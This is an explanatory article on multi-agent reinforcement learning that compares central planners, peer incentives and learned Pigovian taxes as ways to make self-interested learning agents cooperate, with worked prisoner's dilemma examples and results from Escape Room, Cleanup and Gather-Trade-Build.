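# Central planners versus peer incentives for cooperation among learning agents

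## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the power to change rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. When these rewards conflict, the agents often settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Researchers have developed two main remedies, both of which change the rewards. In the first, a planner, which is a single agent or institution, adds to or subtracts from the other agents' rewards to pursue an objective for the group. In the second, known as peer incentives, agents reward and penalise one another, each to increase its own return. Contracts and mediators that agents may accept or reject fall between the two.

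### Agents, policies and games

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Its policy, $\pi_i(a \mid o)$, gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ when it observes $o$.

Several such agents in one environment play a Markov game. At each step, all the agents act at the same time. The current state $s$ and their joint action determine each agent's reward, $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and the probability of each possible next state. An agent may see only part of the state. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

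In independent learning each agent improves its own policy from its own experience and treats the others as part of the scenery. In the simplest version, agent $i$ has adjustable parameters $\theta_i$ and keeps taking small steps uphill on its own expected return $V_i$:

$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. No term for anyone else's return appears in the rule.

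What the environment itself pays is the extrinsic reward. Planners and peers act on a second term, the incentive reward:

$r_i^{tot} = r_i + r_i^{inc}$

The agent learns from the total of its extrinsic and incentive rewards, so whoever sets the incentive reward influences what the agent learns to do. This is why the power to set it matters so much in comparing the schemes. Social welfare means the sum of the agents' extrinsic returns, unless a study uses another measure. The sum excludes incentive rewards because a planner could otherwise raise welfare simply by handing them out.

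### A prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) used these payoffs to test learning agents, and they make a good running example.

The game is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Baumann and colleagues separate two motives for defecting. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it (4 − 3 = 1), and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting (1 − 0 = 1). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while Stag Hunt has only fear and Chicken has only greed.

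A little algebra shows why independent learners end up defecting. Let $p$ be the probability that a player cooperates and $q$ the probability that its opponent does. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and collecting terms gives the player an expected payoff of

$V = 1 + 3q - p$

The player controls only $p$, and raising $p$ lowers its reward by 1 per unit, whatever the opponent does. Each learner therefore reduces its cooperation on every update. Cooperating would give the other player 3, but this benefit is an externality, an effect on others that the learner's own reward does not reflect, so it never enters the learner's update.

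Baumann and colleagues started both learners at a 25 per cent chance of cooperating, which by the formula gives each a payoff of 1.5, or 3 in total. After 4,000 episodes of independent learning, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 per cent and total welfare had fallen to about 2.02, leaving both players worse off. These learners had a single parameter and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not answer defection with defection, and the result does not show how agents that can reciprocate would behave.

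Now suppose a planner fines players slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for defecting. Or suppose there is no planner, and each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.1 whenever the other cooperates. The table gives one player's payoff in each outcome.

| | Both cooperate | It cooperates, other defects | It defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
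| Planner fines defection 1.1 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Each promises 1.1 for cooperation | 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1 |

Under the fine, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2.9 by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and −0.1 by defecting. Both players therefore do better by cooperating, and if they do, the planner never collects the fine. Real learners still try defecting occasionally, so the planner collects a few fines while they learn. In the experiments of Baumann and colleagues, the additional rewards and punishments shrank towards zero as defection became rare. An outsider who could reward players but not fine them would have to give each cooperator 1.1 every round for as long as it wanted cooperation.

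The promises produce the same behaviour in a different way. What a player pays depends on the other's choice, so it does not affect the player's own decision, but the payment it would receive adds 1.1 to the value of cooperating. Both cooperate, each pays and receives 1.1, and each ends with 3. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) analyse a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs but the same greed and fear, and show that the payment for cooperating must exceed any payment for defecting by more than 1 to produce cooperation. Self-interested players would not always choose to make such promises.

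A planner could reproduce the bottom row of the table by taking 1.1 from a lone defector and giving it to the lone cooperator. This scheme would be revenue-neutral, meaning that the transfers sum to zero. A planner's scheme and a peers' scheme can therefore produce the same payoffs, but they differ in who decided on the transfer and what the players could have done about it.

The fine of 1.1 is also smaller than the harm it prevents. Defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 3, whether the other cooperates (from 3 to 0) or defects (from 4 to 1). A Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others, would be 3. A smaller fine is enough here because each player gains exactly 1 from defecting. When agents gain different amounts from doing harm, a charge below the harm fails to deter some actions that harm others more than they benefit the actor, and the planner may not have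 the information needed to set the right charge.

Both remedies have precedents in economics. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), observed that industrialists consider the private product of their operations and not the social product, so self-interest goes wrong wherever the two differ. He proposed taxing the harm or subsidising the benefit. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that sparing a factory's neighbours its smoke harms the factory, so the question is which side should be allowed to harm the other. Later economists drew from his article the "Coase theorem", which says that parties who can bargain without cost reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. The theorem is a natural argument for peer incentives, but Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, points out that Coase did not set out to state a theorem.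 He used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to expose what he saw as the equally fictional reasoning of the Pigouvian tradition.

### Three test environments

In matrix games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single choice. Most of the evidence on planners and peers comes from three richer environments, where agents must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

Escape Room, a small game that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is written ER(*n*, *m*), where *n* is the number of agents. An agent earns 10 for leaving through the door, which opens only if *m* others pull a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1. In the original version, an agent also loses 1 for any move it makes while too few agents are at the lever. An episode ends when someone gets out or after five steps. With two agents and one lever-puller, the best joint return is 10 − 1 = 9, but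 the agent at the lever loses 1 and gets nothing in return. Independent learners either stayed where they started or ran for the door, and their collective return was negative. An incentive of just over 1 would make pulling the lever worthwhile.

When comparing scores in this game, it matters whether incentives are subtracted. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a central planner to Escape Room and subtracts the incentives it gives agents from its score. The best result in ER(5, 2) is then about 26, whereas the agents' extrinsic rewards alone would add up to 28.

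Cleanup, a larger game played on a grid, appears in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents share a field of apples, and an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate aquifer, and above a certain level of waste they do not grow at all. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the aquifer. Cleaning earns nothing, and while an agent is away doing it, the agents still in the field collect the apples it makes possible.

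Hughes and colleagues checked that this is a real dilemma. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage cleaning, and compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed. Free-riders earned more than cleaners when enough others cleaned, but when everyone free-rode, no one earned anything.

Scores on Cleanup can't be compared across versions because later versions changed the game. In the 2018 version, five agents could fine each other with a punishment beam. In 2020, Yang and colleagues disabled the equivalent beam and shrank the map to as little as 7 by 7 cells. To sharpen the dilemma, they also stopped agents from turning, so that agents had to walk to the river to clean it. Without the beam, agents could no longer penalise one another directly and could only offer rewards.

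*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gather-Trade-Build, a small simulated economy. Four or ten agents move about a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins in an open auction, and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Every action takes labour, and building takes 2.1 units, ten times as much as a single move. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its total labour. The agents specialise without being told to. Unskilled agents gather and sell materials, while skilled agents buy them and build.

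The planner in this economy is a tax authority. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 per cent in increments of 5 points. At the end of the year it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among all agents. Its objective is either equality multiplied by productivity (the total of all coins) or a sum of utilities that gives more weight to the poor.

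That choice of objective matters because, in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. On total income alone, the best tax would have been none. The economy is also not a clear case of a social dilemma; Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had shown it to be one. A planner does well in Gather-Trade-Build by finding a good trade-off between rich and poor, whereas in Escape Room or Cleanup it has to get agents to cooperate when their individual incentives discourage it.

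### Where the schemes differ

Incentive schemes differ in whose objective they serve, who pays for them, what the incentive-setter can observe, and whether recipients can refuse.

Baumann and colleagues' planner maximises the sum of the players' returns. The tax planner in Gather-Trade-Build maximises whatever balance of equality and output its designers choose. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 peer scheme, each agent adjusts the rewards it gives to raise its own extrinsic return, so the group benefits only to the extent that the giver's gain coincides with everyone else's. A planner is no more benevolent than its objective, and the agents in these experiments have no say in choosing that objective.

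In practice, the schemes differ most in where the reward for incentives comes from. An unrestricted planner can create reward from nothing, which is easy in a simulation but expensive elsewhere, so Baumann and colleagues add a penalty for incentives to the planner's objective and also test a revenue-neutral version. Taxation in Gather-Trade-Build is revenue-neutral by design, because every coin collected goes back to the agents. Peers must supply incentives themselves, and in the 2020 scheme the objective an agent uses to tune its incentives includes a penalty for giving them. This allows second-order free-riding, because an agent does even better if another agent provides the incentive it benefits from.

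Methods for setting incentives differ in how much they require the incentive-setter to know. The tax planner of Zheng and colleagues sees every agent's inventory, the state of the market and last year's incomes, but not the agents' skills, much as a real tax office sees earnings and not ability. The basic method of Baumann and colleagues requires far more information, including the internal parameters of each learner's policy and the direction in which they are about to change. Because agents in adversarial settings may have reason to hide these, Baumann and colleagues also propose estimating them from observed actions. Peer incentives require detailed information too. In the ideal version of the 2020 scheme, each agent has a perfect model of the others' parameters. In the decentralised version, each agent learns this model, but still needs to know what the others observe and earn.

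Recipients cannot refuse an incentive in any of these schemes. Taxes are compulsory, and Yang and colleagues state that their method assumes recipients cannot refuse, adding that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and not others. Refusal matters even for payments, because a payment also changes what a learning agent learns to do. It matters more for fines. In the prisoner's dilemma above, either player would agree to a fine that applied to both, since it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. Either would do better still, with a payoff of 4, under a fine that applied only to the other.

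## The case for a planner that shapes how agents learn

A planner can make self-interested agents take account of their effects on others. Its objective is the sum of all agents' returns, so it gains by penalizing any action that causes the group a net loss. A peer, by contrast, gains only by correcting harms to itself.

Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with no limit on its incentives can always remove the dilemma by giving each agent an extra reward equal to the sum of the others' rewards, $r_i^p = \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$. Each agent's total reward then equals social welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, each player gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 to a player's reward whatever the opponent does.

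A planner also avoids two weaknesses of leaving cooperation to the agents themselves. First, Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that reciprocity and social norms are often not enough to produce cooperation, and that enforcing norms often leads to second-order free-riding, where agents leave the enforcement to others. A single planner has no other enforcer to rely on. Second, Yang and colleagues, who proposed a peer incentive scheme in 2020 and a planner in 2022, observe that peer incentives require somebody to deploy agents that can give them, and perhaps nobody will. Their planner needs only agents that learn from rewards it can change. It does not choose the agents' actions or rewrite their policies.

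### Paying everyone the group total

In theory, sharing everyone's rewards always works without the planner having to learn, but it requires the planner to keep handing out rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner would hand out 6 every round for as long as the players cooperated, whereas it would not have to impose a fine of 1.1 for defecting once they cooperated.

The planner can avoid the expense by pooling all rewards and giving each agent an equal share. But a pool aligns the agents' interests only if it contains everything they care about. Yang and colleagues call paying everyone the average a trivial and suboptimal solution, giving the example that uniform redistribution of income leads to low productivity. In the Gather-Trade-Build economy, agents can pool coins but not labour. With ten agents, a builder who earned 10 coins for a house would keep 1 coin and still bear all the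 labour.

Pooling rewards also makes learning harder, because an agent that receives the group total has to work out its own contribution from a number that mostly reflects what others did. If the rewards of $N$ agents vary independently and with equal variance, the total has $N$ times the variance of one agent's reward, so an agent needs roughly $N$ times as many episodes to detect the same effect of its own action. A targeted incentive instead rewards the agent that did something useful, at the time it acted.

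A mixture of individual and collective rewards may work better. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, studied agents that harvest apples from a shared tree, and report that a hybrid reward reduced collapses caused by overharvesting. They inferred the collective component by ranking past episodes by how well the group withstood disruptions, rather than using a simple group total.

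### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues wanted a planner that could find smaller incentives by itself. The planner tries to maximise welfare, $V(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N) = \sum_i V_i$, which depends on the agents' policies and counts only extrinsic rewards, so the incentives do not appear in it. If a planner with parameters $\theta_p$ raises a fine, the agents' current policies stay the same, and so does welfare. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_p} V$ is therefore zero, and the planner cannot learn by following it.

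A fine works only through what the agents learn next. Each agent takes the step

$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} (V_i + V_i^p)$

where $V_i^p$ is the incentive reward it expects from the planner. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner maximise welfare as it will be after this step, $V(\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N + \Delta\theta_N)$. If the steps are small, a first-order approximation gives

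$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} V$

On the right-hand side, only $\Delta\theta_i$ depends on the planner's parameters, and within it only the part that comes from $V_i^p$. Differentiating leaves

$\nabla_{\theta_p} V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta_i \, (\nabla_{\theta_p} \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i^p)^\top \, \nabla_{\theta_i} V$

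Each agent contributes one term to the sum. The factor in brackets is the planner's effect on the agent's learning step, and $\nabla_{\theta_i} V$ is the effect of that step on welfare. The planner strengthens an incentive when the incentive pushes agents in a direction that helps the group. The sum is a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through another agent's learning update.

Suppose the planner applies this rule to the prisoner's dilemma, where it controls only a fine $f$ for defecting and each player directly adjusts its probability of cooperating. A player that cooperates with probability $p$ expects to pay $f(1-p)$, so $V^p = -f(1-p)$. The slope of $V^p$ in $p$ is $f$, which rises by 1 when the fine rises by 1, so the planner's effect on the learning step is 1. Before fines, the two players' payoffs add up to $2 + 2p + 2q$, where $q$ is the other player's probability of cooperating,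 so the effect of the step on welfare is 2. Because both effects are positive, the planner keeps raising the fine. The slope of a player's own payoff, including the fine, is $f - 1$, so both players begin to cooperate more once the fine passes 1.

By this calculation alone, the fine could keep growing, but the planner's objective penalizes incentives, and Baumann and colleagues also cap each incentive at 3.

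Baumann and colleagues took the idea of looking ahead from LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an earlier algorithm in which an agent shapes its opponent's next learning step. A LOLA agent does this for its own advantage, which does not always promote cooperation. The planner in their method has the same ability, but its objective is everyone's return.

The planner learns reasonably fast while the players are undecided but very slowly once they have settled on defection, which the worked example does not show. In the experiments, the learners adjusted a parameter that determines $p$ through an S-shaped curve, rather than $p$ itself. This multiplies both factors in the planner's rule by $p(1-p)$. Together, the two multipliers come to about 0.035 when the chance of cooperating is 25 per cent and about 0.0001 when it is 1 per cent. Baumann and colleagues report runs that begin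 at 25 per cent, so their results do not show whether the planner can get a group to cooperate when it already defects almost all the time.

### Results in three games

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In all three, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator gets 2. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 episodes. In the switch-off row, the agents played another 4,000 episodes without the planner.

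| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner, then switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Revenue-neutral planner | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

With the planner present, all three games end in nearly complete cooperation. The planner first rewards cooperation, which is rare enough at that stage that the rewards add up to little. Once the players mostly cooperate, punishing defection takes less total incentive than rewarding cooperation, and the planner stops rewarding mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare rises from about 2 to almost 6, the maximum. The gain is smaller in Chicken, where welfare was already 5.44 without a planner because a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn 5.5.

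Whether cooperation outlasts the planner depends on whether it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone. It is an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, where a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the planner can be removed once both players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, and cooperation disappears within the 4,000 further episodes. The gain in Chicken is only 0.5, so the players move away from cooperation more slowly. Chicken's figure of 53.8 per cent has a standard deviation of 29.4 points across runs and probably reflects a decline still under way, not a stable level. The planner can therefore be temporary in some games, but the prisoner's dilemma needs a permanent one, even if it seldom has to act.

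The revenue-neutral planner does well in Chicken and worst in Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that in Chicken no player wants mutual defection anyway, so the planner only has to discourage lopsided outcomes, which it can do by taking from the defector and giving to the cooperator. In Stag Hunt it would be more effective to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, but transfers between players cannot raise or lower both players' rewards at once.

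That explains why transfers are a weaker tool in Stag Hunt, though they are still sufficient in theory. If a lone defector had to give 1.1 to the lone cooperator, cooperating would yield 1.1 rather than 1 against a defector, and 3 rather than 0.9 against a cooperator. The reported average of 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points over ten runs, is consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures. A likely reason for the failures is that transfers matter only when one player cooperates and the other defects, which becomes rare as both players settle on defection. The planner then has to find the right transfer before it runs out of outcomes to learn from.

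In the last row, the planner estimates expected payoffs from sampled play instead of calculating them with exact formulas, as it would have to in any complicated environment. Cooperation falls sharply in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. It holds up in Stag Hunt, perhaps because cooperation there is already an equilibrium and even imprecise incentives can lead to it. The planner that relied on estimates also used wastefully large incentives. In Stag Hunt they averaged 4.89 per round, compared with 0.45 with exact values, even though cooperation can add at most 4 to welfare.

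Baumann and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, who learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present and to defect without it. They conclude that the method scales easily to more agents. However, each player still made a single choice between two actions, and all players faced the same payoffs.

### Longer games and the problem of delayed credit

The MetaGrad method of Yang and colleagues extends the look-ahead idea to games such as Escape Room and Cleanup, where agents act over many steps and their policies are neural networks. They describe the planner's task as a two-level problem. On the upper level, the planner chooses incentives to maximise the group's return minus the cost of the incentives. On the lower level, each agent chooses a policy to maximise its own return under those incentives, and these policies determine how well the planner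 does.

Ideally the planner would fix its incentives, wait until the agents had finished learning, measure welfare, and only then make one adjustment. Reinforcement learning takes far too many episodes for this to be practical. MetaGrad instead adjusts the incentives after every learning step, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agents play under the current incentives, and each updates its policy from the result.
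2. The agents play again with their updated policies.
3. The planner measures the group's return in this fresh play and traces it back, through the agents' updates, to the incentives that caused them.
4. The planner adjusts its incentives, and the agents use the same fresh play for their next update.

Writing $\hat\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s updated parameters, $J$ for the group's return and $\psi$ for the cost of the incentives, the planner follows

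$\sum_i (\nabla_{\theta_p} \hat\theta_i)^\top \, \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} J - \nabla_{\theta_p} \psi$

MetaGrad's rule has the same two factors as the rule of Baumann and colleagues, the effect of the incentives on each agent's learning and the effect of that learning on the group. The rules differ in where the planner measures the effect on the group. The older rule measures it at the agents' old policies and relies on the steps being small, while MetaGrad measures it in play that the updated agents have produced. The agents need that play for their next update anyway, so this measurement requires no additional episodes. The older rule also became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it from matrix games to Escape Room, where MetaGrad outperformed it.

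A simpler design treats the planner as one more reinforcement learning agent, with incentives as its actions and the group's return as its reward. Yang and colleagues built this version as a comparison and call it dual-RL. It failed in Escape Room for a reason that applies to any planner of this kind. Reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later in the same episode, but an incentive affects the agents' behaviour only by changing what they learn, and this effect builds up over many later episodes. The planner's reward in any one episode therefore contains no information about the incentives it chose in that episode.

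Dual-RL can still succeed by luck. An incentive from an early episode changes the agents' behaviour, the group's return rises in a later episode, and the planner credits the right incentive because it happens to be offering it again. In Escape Room, only one of eight dual-RL runs succeeded, and it used the random seed Yang and colleagues had used to tune the method's settings.

The problem is worse in Escape Room because incentives must pass a threshold to have any effect. An agent loses 1 by pulling the lever, so an incentive of 0.9 changes nothing, and a planner that tries it learns nothing about whether a larger one would work. Cleanup has a similar but more complicated threshold, because a cleaner gives up the apples it could have collected. In Gather-Trade-Build, by contrast, agents earn something under any tax, and the gap between MetaGrad and dual-RL was much smaller.

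MetaGrad reached the best possible score in both versions of Escape Room that Yang and colleagues tried. After subtracting the incentives, it scored about 26 with five agents and two lever-pullers, and about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. In a two-agent room, the agent that pulled the lever received an incentive of slightly more than 1 in most episodes. The incentive to the agent that left through the door fell to zero, so the planner had also learned not to reward that agent for what it would do anyway.

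In Cleanup, with two agents on a 7 by 7 map, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. It achieved high welfare, measured against the benchmark of a single policy that controlled both agents. Under dual-RL, the agents occasionally cleaned but then immediately competed for the apples that appeared. These problems are small and have known solutions, so success on them shows that the credit problem is solvable but not that the solution extends to large populations. MetaGrad also uses every agent's parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that a planner could instead model the agents from their behaviour, as earlier methods have done, but in their experiments the planner has direct access to this information.

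### A planner that does not look inside the agents

Direct access to agents is hard to justify when different companies or people own them. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes this requirement by having the planner predict which action would be best for an agent under the present rewards, rather than how the agent will learn. The planner then changes the rewards until the agent's best action is also best for the group.

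To do this, IQ-Flow records earlier episodes and estimates three values for each action an agent could take: its value to the agent from extrinsic rewards alone, its value to the agent with incentives included, and its value to the group. It makes these estimates with offline reinforcement learning, which infers the value of better behaviour from recorded behaviour without the agents having to try it. If the agent's best action with incentives differs from the group's best action, a dilemma remains, and the planner shifts the incentives. If the agent would have chosen the group's best action without an incentive, a penalty discourages the planner from offering one.

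In a matrix game, this means pushing both greed and fear below zero, so that cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The planner still uses a meta-gradient, but it takes the gradient through updates to its own value estimates instead of through the agents' learning. It therefore does not need to know the agents' parameters or learning methods, but it must still observe every agent's actions and rewards.

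In the five-agent Escape Room, IQ-Flow reached the optimum faster than MetaGrad. It also reached the optimum in the ten-agent room, where Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce MetaGrad's success. Their implementation of MetaGrad did no better there than agents without incentives. They report optimal scores of 28 and 45 for the two rooms, without subtracting the incentives. The failed replication matters more than the difference in speed because it suggests that MetaGrad's results depend on implementation details that are hard to transfer, although an error in the replication could also explain the failure.

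In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow's best runs matched the return of agents given the shared reward, and MetaGrad came close. Both planners gave the cleaner similar incentives, but MetaGrad also gave them to the harvester, which didn't need them. IQ-Flow's performance became erratic late in training. Guresti and colleagues attribute this to the agents' policies drifting too far from the incentive scheme, and they stabilised training by resetting the agents to a blank state every 1,000 episodes. This is possible in a simulator, but a planner cannot reset agents that belong to other people.

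Guresti and colleagues also trained an incentive function, froze it, and let agents learn under the fixed rule. These agents learned much faster than agents given the shared reward and reached a higher return. This is direct evidence that a targeted scheme can be better than giving every agent the group total, even with only two agents, when the noise from other agents' rewards should be smallest. The comparison does not count the episodes the planner needed to find the rule. Freezing the rule also prevents agents from gaming the planner's later adjustments.

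### Learning a Pigovian tax

The planners described so far learn whatever incentives raise welfare, without reference to any particular theory of what the incentives should be. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, start from Pigou's proposal that the charge should reflect the externality. LOPT stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. They define an agent's externality as the welfare lost when that agent alone departs from the best joint action:

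$E_i = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a^*_{-i}, a_i)$

Here $Q$ is the group's expected return from state $s$, $a^*$ is the best joint action, and $(a^*_{-i}, a_i)$ is the same joint action except that agent $i$ does $a_i$. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 6 in total and a lone defection gives 4, so the externality of defecting is 2. If the planner deducts 2, the lone defector is left with 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Hua and colleagues' printed formula adds the externality to the agent's reward, which would reward defection, but their proofs subtract it.

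Even as a deduction, this charge is smaller than the Pigovian tax of 3, because the formula subtracts the defector's gain of 1 from the harm. The charge is enough in this example, but a charge equal to the net loss deters an action only if the agent's gain is less than half the harm to others. Suppose an action gains an agent 2 and reduces the others' total payoff by 3. The formula charges the group's net loss of 1, so the agent still gains 1. A tax equal to the harm of 3 would deter the action.

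The planner does not calculate this charge directly. It sets a tax rate $\tau_i$ and an allowance share $\delta_i$ for each agent, and agent $i$'s incentive reward is

$F_i = -\tau_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \tau_j r_j$

The planner taxes a fraction of each agent's earnings and redistributes the proceeds. In a two-agent Escape Room, suppose it taxes the agent that leaves through the door at 20 per cent and gives the proceeds to the agent at the lever, which it doesn't tax. The agent at the door keeps 8 of its 10. The agent at the lever receives 2, which turns its loss of 1 into a gain of 1.

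This arrangement has a timing problem in Cleanup. An agent should receive its allowance when it cleans, but the apples that fund the allowance appear later. Hua and colleagues add a "bank" that stores tax revenue, and at each step the planner also decides what fraction of the stored revenue to release. A penalty in the planner's training discourages any gap between total taxes and total allowances, so the scheme is close to revenue-neutral without having to balance at every step.

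Hua and colleagues connect the formula to the theory with two theorems. In Theorem 1, they prove that, for any agent at any step, some tax and allowance rates make $F_i$ equal to the optimal charge. For an agent that does harm, they set the allowance to zero and the tax rate to the externality divided by the agent's reward. This requires a reward to tax, so they assume that agents are taxed only when they have one. The rate exceeds 1 when the harm is larger than the reward, but the implementation keeps tax rates between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 1 from an apple therefore cannot pay more than 1 for taking it, whatever the harm.

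Theorem 2 concerns whether a planner will find such rates by maximising welfare. The proof is by contradiction. If the planner's rates maximised welfare but some agent still gained from a harmful action, the agent would take that action and welfare would be lower than other rates could achieve. The conclusion is that the learned charges are "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal ones, meaning that they deter the harmful actions but may differ in size from the externality. The theorem applies to a planner that has already found the best rates, and does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find them. It also assumes that the optimal charge deters every harmful action, which is untrue when an agent's gain exceeds half the harm it does.

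Both theorems assume away much of the difficulty by treating the other agents as part of the environment, fixed at their best actions. In a social dilemma, the other agents usually aren't taking their best actions, and the effect of one agent's choice depends on theirs. In an Escape Room that requires two lever-pullers, for example, pulling the lever has a large benefit if another agent pulls too and none otherwise. An incentive that is right when every agent acts optimally may therefore be wrong while they are still learning.

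In the experiments, LOPT reached the best possible return in rooms with two and three agents and, unlike some other methods, did not relapse. This is surprising because Hua and colleagues train their planner by ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum of rewards, the approach that failed for Yang and colleagues. Hua and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their rooms were smaller, and the form of their incentives may also help. A network that outputs rates between 0 and 1 typically begins near the middle, with a tax of about 50 per cent and an equal split of the proceeds. In the two-agent room, that would already give the agent at the lever more than the 1 it loses, so the planner would start above the threshold that stopped dual-RL.

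LOPT also went further than the other planners in Cleanup. With two agents, it came near the best welfare on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, even though the agents could turn, which some earlier experiments had not allowed. Hua and colleagues then tried five agents on a map of 18 by 25 cells where apples grew much more slowly. In one episode they analysed, the agents divided the work. Two only harvested and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full-time and was supported by allowances, and two did both, receiving money for cleaning and paying tax on apples. LOPT outperformed the methods it was compared with in this setting, but the comparison did not include any of the peer incentive schemes that Hua and colleagues had tested on the smaller problems.

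### Guarantees for a planner that learns agents' costs

MetaGrad and IQ-Flow have been tested in experiments but come with no guarantee that they will find good incentives, and LOPT's theorems do not cover its learning process. Work in control theory proves such guarantees for simpler agents. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that has a target behavior for each agent but does not know the agent's costs.

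In the model, agent $i$ chooses a number $x_i$ and pays a private cost $\ell_i(x_i)$ plus an incentive $p_i x_i$, where the planner sets the price $p_i$. One agent in the simulation has the cost $x + 0.5x^2$ and can choose any value between −1 and 1. Without an incentive it chooses −1, but the planner wants 0.5. A planner that knew the cost could calculate that a subsidy of 1.5 per unit ($p_i = -1.5$) leaves the agent with a cost of $0.5x^2 - 0.5x$, which is lowest at 0.5.

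A planner that does not know an agent's cost has to infer it from how the agent responds to different prices. Vasileiou and colleagues have the planner alternate between probing and exploiting. When probing, it sets random prices and uses the responses to improve its estimate of each agent's cost. When exploiting, it sets the price that would be correct if its estimate were accurate. It returns to probing whenever it has less information than a set schedule requires.

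They measure performance by regret, the sum over all rounds of the squared distance between what the agents did and what the planner wanted. A planner with full information would have zero regret. They prove that after $t$ rounds, regret is at most a constant times $t^{\gamma} \log t$, where the designer can choose any $\gamma$ from 2/3 up to but not including 1. Because this bound grows more slowly than $t$, the average regret per round goes to zero, though slowly. With the best choice, $\gamma = 2/3$, going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the bound on average regret only fivefold.

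The proof requires strong assumptions:

- Each agent's cost depends only on its own action, so the agents do not affect one another's costs at all.
- Each agent responds to a price immediately and perfectly.
- The planner knows that the costs are polynomials of a given degree, and their curvature stays within known limits.
- The noise in the planner's observations is independent of the agents' responses.

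The planner may still care about the combined result, but the agents face no social dilemma like the one in Cleanup. The simulation that tracks total regret has three agents.

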